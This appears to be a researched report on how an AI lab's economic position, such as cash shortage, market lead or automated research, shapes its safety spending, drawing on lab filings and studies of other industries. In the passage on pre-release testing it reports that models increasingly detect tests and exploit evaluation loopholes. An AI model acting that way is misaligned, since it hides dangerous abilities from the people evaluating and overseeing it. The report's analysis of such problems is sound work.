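# How an AI Lab's Economic Conditions Shape Its Investment in Safety

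## What counts as safety investment, and which economic conditions matter?

An AI lab invests in safety when it spends money, staff time or computing power, delays a release, or gives up revenue to lower the risk of harm from its models. These harms include failures of the model itself, a loss of human control over AI systems, and crimes that people commit with a model's help, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. How much a lab invests depends largely on what its managers want and what the lab can afford.

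A lab's economic position affects both how much money it has for safety and what it gives up by spending that money on safety. AI progress may fall short of what investors paid for, making money scarce (capability disappointment). A lab may pull so far ahead that rivals cannot match its models, and earn profits above the normal return on capital (capability rents). Or AI systems may take over nearly all AI research, causing capability to rise quickly (rapid full automation). Labs publish little about any of this, so researchers rely on studies of other industries, economic models and a handful of episodes as well as measurements.

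### Frontier labs and their money

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Labs earn money from customers, who pay subscriptions for chatbots and coding tools or pay by use to run the models inside their own software. Investors supply the rest of the labs' funding, and Google DeepMind can draw on its parent company, Alphabet.

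Investors provided a large part of the money in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, broke down the spending of three labs for which it could find figures. The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's near-final projections for the year. The columns for Minimax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs, come from documents the companies published for their January 2026 share offerings.

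| US$ million | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Revenue covered 46 percent of expenses at Anthropic, 17 percent at Minimax and 9 percent at Z.ai. A lab with such a shortfall stays open only while investors expect it to be worth more later. Anthropic's accounts have since improved. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

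Computing power is the largest expense in every column. A lab divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), treats these uses as competing for the same chips. Serving customers means inference, which is running finished models to answer questions or write code. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Much of it consists of experiments, and the final run that produces a released model takes a minority of the spending, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Safety research makes the models less likely to cause harm. Chip time used for safety brings in no revenue and usually does nothing for the next model, so extra computing for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research.

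A lab's total spending on computing is hard to cut at short notice. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and Anthropic obtains most of its capacity under multi-year commitments made well before the chips go into service. A lab whose sales disappoint must still pay for that capacity, but within months it can change how it divides the chips and how many people it employs.

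### What Anthropic's share filing discloses

Better figures became available on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. From the accounts in the filing, Gan calculated that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for 2025, which rest on press reports, put research at 60 percent of computing costs, so the two estimates for that year roughly agree despite using different sources.

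The 73 percent is a minimum share for everything except paid service, measured in dollars rather than chips. It includes free users, the company's own use of its models and some of the safety work, so it is not the share that goes to capability research. It also doesn't represent the industry. OpenAI moved the other way, with research and development taking about three quarters of its computing spending in 2024 and, Epoch AI estimates, roughly half of its computing in 2025.

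The accounts do not allow the same calculation for safety. Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An outsider can set an upper limit on the cost of serving paying customers, but cannot tell how much of the rest goes to making models stronger and how much to making them safer. Gan concludes that labs do not yet keep the accounts needed to audit safety spending.

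In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing's prose closely and thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one reader's judgement, and a company has every reason to sound like an ordinary business in such a filing, so the tone is weak evidence either way of how Anthropic will behave.

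### Forms of safety investment, and how badly anyone can measure them

The best public figure for a lab's safety share, the fraction of its computing power or research budget that goes to safety work, is about 6 percent. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) and covers only research and development computing during July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic estimated it by labeling that week's work on a best-effort basis. A single week may be unrepresentative because it could fall during a big training run, when all other work takes a smaller share of computing, or just after one.

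Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. If all of it had gone to research, 6 percent would have been about $540 million. That is a rough ceiling, and the true sum was lower if the week in July was typical.

Others have proposed or pledged far more than 6 percent. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to one safety programme in 2023. The comparison with Anthropic's figure is loose because a budget includes salaries. If safety researchers use fewer chips each than their colleagues, safety's share of a lab's payroll will be higher than its share of the lab's computing.

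A share also doesn't show growth in the absolute amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a lab could halve its safety share over a year and still double the computing that its safety researchers use. Whether the share or the absolute amount matters depends on how safety research works, which nobody understands well. Gan assumes in the main model that the share determines how fast a lab learns about safety. If researchers instead need a certain number of experiments regardless of the lab's size, the absolute amount is the better measure.

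The published breakdowns don't include even a figure like the 6 percent for safety staff. Epoch AI's breakdown has no line for them, and for Anthropic it could not separate pay from other costs. A headcount would also be hard to interpret, since an engineer who gets a model to follow instructions more reliably both lowers a risk and improves the product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition of capability work that experts could apply consistently, and they judged the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They recommend counting doubtful work as capability work, because a company under a limit on such work would have reason to relabel it. A lab that wants credit for safety has a similar incentive to label doubtful work as safety work, which inflates the safety share it reports.

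Security spending raises a different problem because the measures that protect the public also protect trade secrets. They keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and running the copy without safeguards. A lab with no concern for the public would still pay for many of these measures, and outsiders can't tell from the accounts above how much more a careful lab spent.

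Some safety work is part of running the product. Safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, use computing power whenever customers use the service. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a sample disclosure that lists classifiers separately, at 4 percent of all computing, beside another 4 percent for research that does not advance capabilities. The percentages are illustrative, but under them a lab that counts its classifiers as a cost of serving customers would report half the safety effort of an identical lab that counts them as safety work.

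Testing before release is naturally measured in time, but the number of days a lab spends on it has become a worse guide to what the lab learns. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after the model is released. A lab could therefore test for longer than it did two years earlier and still learn less.

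Delaying or withholding releases may be the most expensive form of safety investment, but the cost does not appear in a lab's accounts. It is the revenue the lab would otherwise have earned, which nobody observes. Anthropic states in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. A shortage of computing power is another possible explanation. Anthropic states that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply, and a lab that cannot serve every customer gives up less revenue by holding back a new model.

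Policies are the easiest thing to count. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. But a lab can publish a framework without spending more. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 also commits six AI and chip companies to monitoring their models and to outside audits, but it doesn't set an amount of computing for safety research.

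Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that labs regularly report how much computing they use for each category of work, such as capability research, safety research and service to customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. This would replace one week of best-effort labels with a verified series. Someone would still have to draw the line between categories, which Westover and Sheffield found very hard.

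### Defining the three conditions by what an outsider can see

The economic conditions differ in four observable ways: a lab's cash and access to capital, its profit margin, its lead over rivals, and the share of its research that AI does.

| | Capability disappointment | Capability rents | Rapid full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and access to capital | Cash low relative to commitments; new money dear or unavailable | Ample, from profits or willing investors | Can be either |
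| Profit margin | Negative, or shrinking against plan | High and lasting | Can be either |
| Lead over rivals | Too small to charge for, or the whole field has stalled | Large enough that customers cannot buy an equal model elsewhere | May widen or vanish within months |
| Share of research done by AI | Can be low or high | Can be low or high | Nearly all, with capability rising faster as a result |

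The defining feature of capability disappointment is a financing constraint, meaning that the lab cannot raise money at a reasonable cost even for projects that would pay off. A lab can run large losses without being constrained in this way. Z.ai spent more than eleven times its revenue in the first half of 2025 and then sold shares to the public in January 2026. A lab with a large bank balance can still be constrained, because the balance has to cover what the lab has promised to pay. Anthropic held about $131 billion in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, against computing commitments of roughly $800 billion.

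High margins can also mislead, because a general shortage of chips lets every lab charge more for a while, including labs with unexceptional models. Capability rents are profits that come from a lead, so the test is whether the margin lasts once rivals get more chips and release their next models. A lab with a clear lead may also show no profit because it spends everything it earns on research.

The share of research that AI carries out is the hardest of the four to observe. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its research and development computing in the same week of July 2026, but the share of ideas or progress that came from AI could be much higher or lower. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative,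 saying it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it did not settle the question.

The conditions can overlap. One lab may earn capability rents while its rivals run out of money, and a lab that automates its research first may gain a lead large enough to earn rents as well. A change in safety spending will often have more than one of these causes.

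### An illustrative decision rule

A small model helps to keep the causes apart. Suppose that a lab spends s million dollars on safety, and chooses s to make this sum as small as possible:

p0 · exp(−ks) · B + (1 + c + d) · s

The left-hand term is the expected loss from an accident. B is what the accident would cost the lab, in millions of dollars, p0 is the probability of an accident if the lab spends nothing on safety, and k is how fast spending lowers that probability. The right-hand term is the cost of the spending. Each dollar spent costs the lab the dollar itself plus c and d. The shadow cost of cash, c, is the additional value a firm gives up when it spends a dollar while money is scarce. The last term, d, is the part of the expected prize for being ahead that the lab loses with each dollar it diverts from speed.

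The lab should keep spending until the next dollar prevents exactly as much expected loss as it costs. At that point k · p0 · B · exp(−ks) equals 1 + c + d, and solving for s gives

s = (1/k) · ln( k · p0 · B / (1 + c + d) )

If the fraction inside the logarithm is one or less, the lab spends nothing. Let p0 be 0.1 and k be 0.02, so about $35 million of spending halves the probability of an accident. All the inputs below are invented.

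| Case | B ($ million) | c | d | Safety spending s | Probability of an accident that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | about $150 million | 0.5% |
| Capability disappointment | 2,000 | 1 | 0 | about $35 million | 5% |
| Capability rents | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | about $265 million | 0.05% |
| Automation with a race | 100,000 | 0 | 19 | about $115 million | 1% |

In the capability disappointment scenario, the lab is worth less, so it has less to lose in an accident. This alone cuts safety spending from $150 million to about $70 million. Scarce cash cuts it by another $35 million. If the shadow cost of cash rose from 1 to 3, the lab would stop spending on safety altogether.

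A lab with capability rents spends the most on safety, because it has a valuable business to protect and is not short of money. A lab that has automated its research and is in a race has an equally valuable business, so the $150 million difference in spending between the two cases comes entirely from d, which measures how much losing time hurts the lab. Because the lab has so much at stake, its spending falls below the baseline only when the race is fierce enough to push d above 9. If no rival is close, d may be near zero, and a lab that has automated its research would behave like one that earns rents.

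d may already be above zero. Anthropic says that demand exceeds its capacity and that frontier research comes first. Gan infers that the company sells less computing than customers would buy, and so values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals. The inference relies on Anthropic's description of itself.

B includes only the lab's own loss, so harm to others counts only where courts, regulators or angry customers make the lab bear it. If an accident in the baseline case cost society $1 trillion, a planner who counted the whole loss would spend about $380 million on safety, and even the lab with capability rents would spend less than that. The rule also holds p0 and k fixed, although AI that speeds up research might well change both, by making models more dangerous and safety work more productive. Evidence from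 companies can test whether safety spending falls when cash is scarce, rises with what a firm stands to lose, and falls when delay costs more, as the rule predicts. It cannot test the predicted sizes of these effects, because they depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

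## Do companies short of money cut safety?

In established industries, companies tend to become less safe when they run short of money. The effects are mostly modest, and the evidence is more consistent for cash than for debt. Researchers seldom see what companies spend on safety, so they count injuries, accidents or breaches of safety rules instead. A rise in injuries can come from a smaller safety budget or from staff working faster or for longer hours.

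### Why safety is easy to cut

A financing constraint often arises because managers know more about a project than outside investors do. Investors who cannot judge a project demand a higher return, so raising new money costs a company more than using cash it has already earned. If a company requires a 10 percent return on its own cash and outside investors require 15 percent, it will fund a safety project that returns 12 percent only if it has enough cash of its own.

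Debt makes the problem worse because interest payments use up cash, and new investors hesitate to pay for improvements when existing lenders will collect part of the benefit. Golbe and Filer add in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* that outsiders may find safety projects especially hard to judge, so these projects may depend more than most on a company's own cash.

Safety is also poorly protected when managers look for something to cut. Contracts oblige a company to pay its lenders, staff and suppliers and to honour its warranties, but spending on safety usually rests on an unwritten understanding with employees, as Cohn and Wardlaw (2013) point out in *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety*. They argue that delaying the replacement of an old machine, or holding fewer safety meetings, disrupts a company's plans less than cutting production or product development.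 Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety that companies with cash-flow trouble often end up paying lenders "at the expense of softer claims".

The benefits of safety arrive slowly, as fewer stoppages, fewer lawsuits and lower pay for dangerous work. Serious accidents are also rare, so the harm from a cut to safety is hard to see. If a cut doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 2 percent, the company still has an 82 percent chance of getting through the next ten years without one, and the manager who made the cut would probably never learn that it was a mistake.

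Outsiders are unlikely to notice when a company cuts safety spending. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, report that companies do not generally track what they spend on safety. One that did, the drilling company Patterson-UTI, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, or 7 percent of its total income. Government inspectors visited fewer than 1.2 percent of American worksites in 2012, and a company whose standards are well above the legal minimum can make large cuts before it breaks a rule.

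Investigations sometimes reveal safety cuts. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to reduce costs. BP was large and profitable, so the case shows how a budget target can affect maintenance, but it is not evidence about companies that have run out of money.

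### Debt and injuries at American workplaces

Cohn and Wardlaw ran the most thorough test. They matched workplace injury counts for 2002 to 2009, from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, to the financial accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. Their sample covers 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 companies outside finance and regulated utilities. The average workplace recorded about four injuries a year for every 100 employees.

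The main comparison measures each workplace against its own average, a method economists call fixed effects, so it uses only the 7,918 workplaces that appeared in the survey more than once. A steel mill is more dangerous than an office, and its owner may also carry more debt, but neither difference can distort a comparison of the mill with itself. Cohn and Wardlaw also controlled for changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year, such as new machinery or a new safety law.

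When a company's leverage was one standard deviation higher (22 cents more debt per dollar of assets), its workplaces had about 5.6 percent more injuries the following year, relative to the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5 percent higher, so the increase was not limited to minor ones. In industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery, total injuries were 7.7 percent higher. The 5.6 percent increase is larger than existing estimates of how much injuries change when a plant's workers unionise, or when inspectors visit and impose a fine.

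The timing suggests that debt affects safety. Leverage in the two preceding years predicted injuries, but leverage in later years did not, so it is unlikely that the cost of injuries drove the companies into debt. Something else could still have caused both the debt and the injuries. New managers, for example, might borrow more and also neglect safety.

Cash gave a weaker result in this comparison. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries than other companies, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. As their 2013 draft explains, one difficulty is that safety spending uses up cash, so a company that spends more on safety will show less cash in its accounts for that reason alone. They therefore looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

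### Three cash shocks

They found three such events.

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home once at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Companies brought back $312 billion, and those with foreign profits had more cash to use in the United States.
- In August 2007, credit markets seized up. Companies whose loans happened to fall due soon afterwards struggled to replace them and had to find the cash.
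- The oil price rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s in 2009. Oil producers had more cash in the expensive years, including for factories and other workplaces that had nothing to do with oil.

Cohn and Wardlaw matched each workplace whose owner was affected by the shock with a similar workplace whose owner was not. They used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each workplace was to be exposed from characteristics such as size, debt and profitability, then pairs workplaces with nearly equal probabilities. They then compared the changes in injury rates within the pairs, a method called difference-in-differences. As a hypothetical example, if injuries per 100 workers fell from 4.0 to 3.7 at exposed workplaces and from 4.0 to 3.9 at the others, they would attribute 0.1 of the fall at exposed workplaces to the general trend and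 the remaining 0.2 to the extra cash.

| Shock | Exposed workplaces | Measured change in injuries | Implied change if cash flow rose by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday (more cash) | 949 | about 2% fewer | 8.7% fewer |
| Financial crisis (less cash) | 575 | about 3% more | 11.9% fewer |
| Oil price (more cash when it rises) | 150 | about 3% fewer when the price nearly triples | 8.4% fewer |

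The right-hand column gives the range that Cohn and Wardlaw stress, 8.4 to 11.9 percent. That range is for a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, which is very large. It equals about 15 percent of a company's assets, while the average company's entire cash flow was about 10 percent. The tax holiday and the crisis moved cash flow by roughly three tenths of a standard deviation, and Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate even that. The 11.9 percent also looks too high, because the coefficient in their March 2016 manuscript gives about 9 percent when scaled the same way. The measured changes of 2 to 3 percent are a better guide to what happened.

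The method assumes that injuries at the paired workplaces would have moved together without the shock. This is plausible for the tax holiday, since their injury rates had followed nearly the same path beforehand. It is doubtful for the financial crisis, because the exposed workplaces had a different injury trend before 2008, and 59 percent of them were in consumer industries, compared with 21 percent of the comparison workplaces. To address this, Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces on one characteristic at a time, including the earlier injury trend. The estimated effect was positive in all twelve comparisons and statistically significant in eleven. The oil result comes from only 19 companies, so it may not hold more widely.

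Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. For instance, companies with foreign profits might have moved their dangerous work abroad after 2004. Cohn and Wardlaw found no sign that these companies shifted jobs toward their safer workplaces, although the tasks within a workplace could still have changed. The main strength of the evidence is that the shocks affected different companies at different times and the results were all in the same direction. Cohn and Wardlaw could test the role of debt in the tax and oil cases, and the response was stronger at companies with more debt, as expected if the shortage of money were the cause.

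To check whether companies cut safety spending simply because it wasn't worth the money, Cohn and Wardlaw compared injury rates with the value investors placed on the company a year later. A one-standard-deviation rise in injuries went with a 6.1 percent fall in firm value. From this they estimated that an injury costs the company roughly $99,000, mostly through higher pay for risky work, stoppages, insurance and lost productivity. If the estimate is right, companies short of cash were giving up safety spending that would have paid for itself. However, badly run companies may have both low values and many injuries, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against reading the estimate as cause and effect.

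### Airlines

Airlines are a closer parallel to AI labs in that their failures can harm customers as well as employees. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Accidents involve deaths, serious injuries or heavy damage to an aircraft, so airlines can hardly conceal them. Rose compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so an accident could not have reduced the profits it was compared with.

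When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4 percent lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate grew when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which counts against the idea that good management explains both the higher margins and the lower accident rates.

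The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample. At these airlines, a margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with roughly 10 to 13 percent fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear change. Accidents were so rare that this difference could be due to chance. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) found a clearer difference in incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident. The same 5-point increase was associated with about 20 percent fewer reported incidents at the smallest airlines and 10 to 12 percent fewer at mid-sized ones, but with more at the largest. These figures are less reliable because airlines have some discretion over what they report as an incident.

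Rose offers several reasons why smaller airlines might respond more. Large airlines may borrow more easily or have more money of their own. Regulators may watch them more closely, and the public may know more about their safety. The data could not separate these explanations, or show whether the smaller airlines lacked cash or took more risk because they were near bankruptcy. A study of airlines whose debts exceeded their assets suggests the second explanation.

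Earlier researchers had found no link between profits and airline safety, but Rose thinks they had too little data. Accidents are rare enough that the average airline in Rose's sample had 1.3 a year and a fatal one about every six years. One earlier study covered 11 airlines over two four-year periods. Rose needed three decades of records from 35 airlines to detect a link.

Cohn and Wardlaw cite Phillips and Sertsios (2013), who found that airlines in financial distress also mishandled more baggage and had fewer flights arrive on time. This suggests that airlines in trouble let quality slip even where passengers soon notice, though lost baggage is not a safety failure.

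### Recalls, creditors, taxes and profit targets

The pattern also appears in product recalls. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The tests included two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, which makes bad management at a few companies a less likely explanation.

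Lenders can also leave a company short of money by tightening their terms. Many loan contracts contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping the company's net worth above a stated level. If a company breaks one, its lender can demand early repayment, which gives the lender a great deal of influence over the company's budget. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) examined 2,049 American companies with such loans between 2000 and 2017. It used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing companies just below the limit with companies just above it, on the assumption that a small difference in the accounts should not affect safety except through the lender.

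In the year after a company broke a debt covenant, regulators recorded 22 percent more safety violations against it in the full sample, and 25 percent more among companies close to the covenant's limit. Chatterjee and colleagues calculate that penalties rose 83 percent. These figures count enforcement actions, which depend on whether an inspector visits, but injury data for a shorter period pointed in the same direction. The researchers attribute the increase to tighter credit and to job cuts that overwork the remaining staff. They also report that the effect appears only in companies without a credit rating, which find it harder to borrow. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the estimate for rated companies was about two thirds as large and the difference could be due to chance.

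Taxes take cash from a company for reasons that have little to do with how well it is run. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examines 13 increases and 20 cuts in American states' corporate taxes. After an increase, injuries rose 6 percent compared with workplaces in states that didn't change their taxes, and 9.4 percent compared with workplaces just across the state border. The average increase was only 0.8 percentage points of taxable profit, a small loss of cash for such a large response, so the estimates may reflect something else that changed in those states. Tax cuts had no measurable effect on injuries. That result fits poorly with the fall in injuries after the 2004 tax holiday, and leaves open whether companies restore their safety spending when they have more cash again.

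Managers can also feel short of money when the company has plenty. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies that exactly met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts. Such companies are more likely than others to have held down spending to do so. Their injury rates were about 12 percent higher, according to Caskey and Ozel's own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, and where each employee produced more.

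In the same study, the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in three settings: industries with strong unions, states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. In all three settings, an injury costs the company more or costs it sooner, which may be what restrains the cuts.

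### Evidence that debt can make workplaces safer

Unlike the other studies, *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003) found that among companies with low margins, those with more debt had safer workplaces. It used data from safety inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, in thirteen large industries from 1972 to 1987. Its results on profits agree with the other studies, since among companies with the lowest margins, the more profitable ones were safer.

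In their earlier working paper, Golbe and Filer counted serious violations of safety standards in 5,492 inspections of 793 plants. In a simple comparison, more debt went with more violations at profitable companies. Once they allowed for lasting differences between plants, more debt went with fewer violations at these companies. They suggest three reasons why debt might improve safety. Lenders may watch managers closely, managers may take extra care because an accident could push the company into bankruptcy, and a company in debt may favour the kinds of safety that an outsider can check.

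The third reason could reconcile this result with Cohn and Wardlaw's findings. OSHA's safety standards mostly concern equipment and procedures that an inspector can see. A company could keep the guards on its machines but cut training and supervision, and violations would then fall while injuries rose. Cohn and Wardlaw make a similar point about the difference between violations and injuries. This explanation leaves the question open, because Chatterjee and colleagues also counted violations and found more of them when lenders gained power.

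The statistical method may matter more. Golbe and Filer used random effects, which assumes that a plant's lasting characteristics are unrelated to its owner's debt. But they conclude that plants prone to violations tend to belong to companies with more debt, which contradicts the assumption. Cohn and Wardlaw used fixed effects, which do not require this assumption. Their sample is also larger and more recent, so their result on debt deserves more weight, though not enough to dismiss the older one.

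Evidence from private equity buyouts also suggests that debt alone does not make workplaces more dangerous. In a buyout, an investment firm buys a company, usually with borrowed money that the company must then repay. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after buyouts of companies that had been listed on the stock market. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11 to 15 percent. The companies also had fewer safety violations. They cut jobs mainly at their less dangerous workplaces, so the fall in injuries did not come from closing the dangerous ones.

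A buyout changes the owners as well as the debt. *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), an earlier draft by the same researchers, reported no fall in injuries at companies that were already private, and linked the fall at listed companies to relief from pressure for short-term results. This agrees with Caskey and Ozel's finding about profit forecasts. A private equity owner plans to sell the company after some years, and can wait for an investment in safety to pay off if it has enough cash until then.

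Attention from the stock market can improve safety as well as harm it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal controls are weak and unions are scarce. Managers of these companies are also more likely to discuss safety when they present their results. Within the same company, pressure to meet a forecast may therefore harm safety while attention from people who ask about safety improves it.

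Results from hospitals are less reassuring. HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off* describes a study by Song and colleagues of American hospitals between 2009 and 2019. Patient safety worsened after private equity firms bought hospitals, which the researchers attribute mainly to a lack of staff. Deaths fell slightly, perhaps because the hospitals admitted younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere. However, *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* found no evidence that buyouts harmed the health of 56,000 Dutch workers, although many lost income or their jobs. Part of the contrast may be because workers, unlike patients, can demand higher pay for added risk. But hospitals differ from factories in many other ways, and a company can change owners without being short of money.

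### What carries over to AI labs

Much of an AI lab's safety spending is easy to cut for the same reasons as in other industries. If a lab drops research on how to control a future model, the loss may not matter until that model exists. Outsiders would also have trouble seeing the cut, since even Anthropic's published accounts do not separate safety research from capability research. The studies of cash support the decision rule's prediction that safety spending falls when the shadow cost of cash rises, but the size of the effect in factories and airlines is a poor guide to its size in a lab.

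If labs behave like the indebted companies that Golbe and Filer describe, labs will cut some safety work more than the rest. A lab short of money might keep its published safety framework and pre-release tests, because customers and regulators ask about them, but cut research that nobody outside the lab can check.

The findings about debt apply less well to AI labs. Labs have raised most of their money by selling shares, so they have fewer interest payments and fewer lenders who could take control of the budget. However, their long-term commitments to pay for computing power resemble debt. A lab that lists its shares, as Anthropic has filed to do, will also have quarterly forecasts to meet. The study of profit targets may then be a better guide to its behaviour than the studies of debt.

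The largest difference between these companies and AI labs is who suffers the harm. An injured worker costs the employer money through wages, insurance and lost output, and an airline that crashes may lose customers. These costs give a company some reason to stop cutting safety even when cash is very short. A lab has less of this reason, because the victims of a cyberattack carried out with its model may have no dealings with it. Factories and airlines also had to meet legal safety standards throughout the periods studied, whereas most risk management at AI labs is still voluntary. Both differences suggest a lab in financial trouble could cut safety further than these companies did.

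## Do companies close to failure take bigger risks?

A company that has cash can still have a reason to take risks with safety if it is likely to fail. Its owners keep most of the gain if a risk succeeds, while lenders or accident victims bear most of the loss if it doesn't. Evidence from Canadian airlines fits this theory, though evidence from American airlines complicates it. The clearest results come from Texas, where oil and gas drillers broke fewer rules and abandoned fewer wells after the state made them guarantee more of the cost of the damage they might cause.

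### How debt can reward a gamble

The owners of a limited company can lose only what they have invested in it. In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed how this tempts the owners of an indebted company to choose risky projects over safe ones, an effect known as risk-shifting. Suppose a company has $60 million in cash and must repay $100 million next year. If it keeps the cash safe, its lenders will take all of it and its owners will get nothing. If it spends the cash on a rushed product with a 20 percent chance of bringing in $200 million and an 80 percent chance of bringing in nothing, lenders and owners will each get $20 million on average. The owners therefore prefer the gamble, even though it reduces the company's expected value by a third.

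In 1977, Stewart Myers described a related problem, debt overhang, in which owners refuse to pay for a good project because the lenders would collect the benefit. If the owners of the same company put in $10 million for safety improvements that made it worth $30 million more, its assets would rise to $90 million, still less than its debt. The lenders would therefore receive the whole gain, and the owners would lose their $10 million.

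Lenders know about both problems, so they charge more or write limits on risk into the loan. Managers may also refuse a gamble that the owners would like, because they usually lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. At an AI lab, the temptation to gamble is more likely to come from commitments to buy computing power than from loans. If a gamble failed and the lab could no longer meet those commitments, its cloud suppliers would bear part of the loss.

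### When the possible harm exceeds the company's value

A company with no debt can have the same incentive if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because a court can take only the $30,000. His business example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

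Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and its product has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $15 million safety measure would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $1 billion, so society would gain about $67 for every dollar spent. But the owners can lose only their $1 billion, so the measure would save them just $10 million in expected losses, and they would turn it down. Even with the measure, the expected harm would equal the company's value. Society might be better off if the company closed, but the owners would keep it running.

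In Shavell's model, a company with very few assets takes no care, and care rises as assets grow. A company that is losing value therefore has less and less reason to be careful, even if it has no debt. More assets fully correct this only if the company is worth at least as much as the harm it could cause. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger companies.

| Company's value | Possible harm | Share of the harm the owners ignore | Most the owners would pay to cut the chance by 1 percentage point | Value of that cut to society |
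|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 99% | $10 million | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | none | $1 billion | $1 billion |
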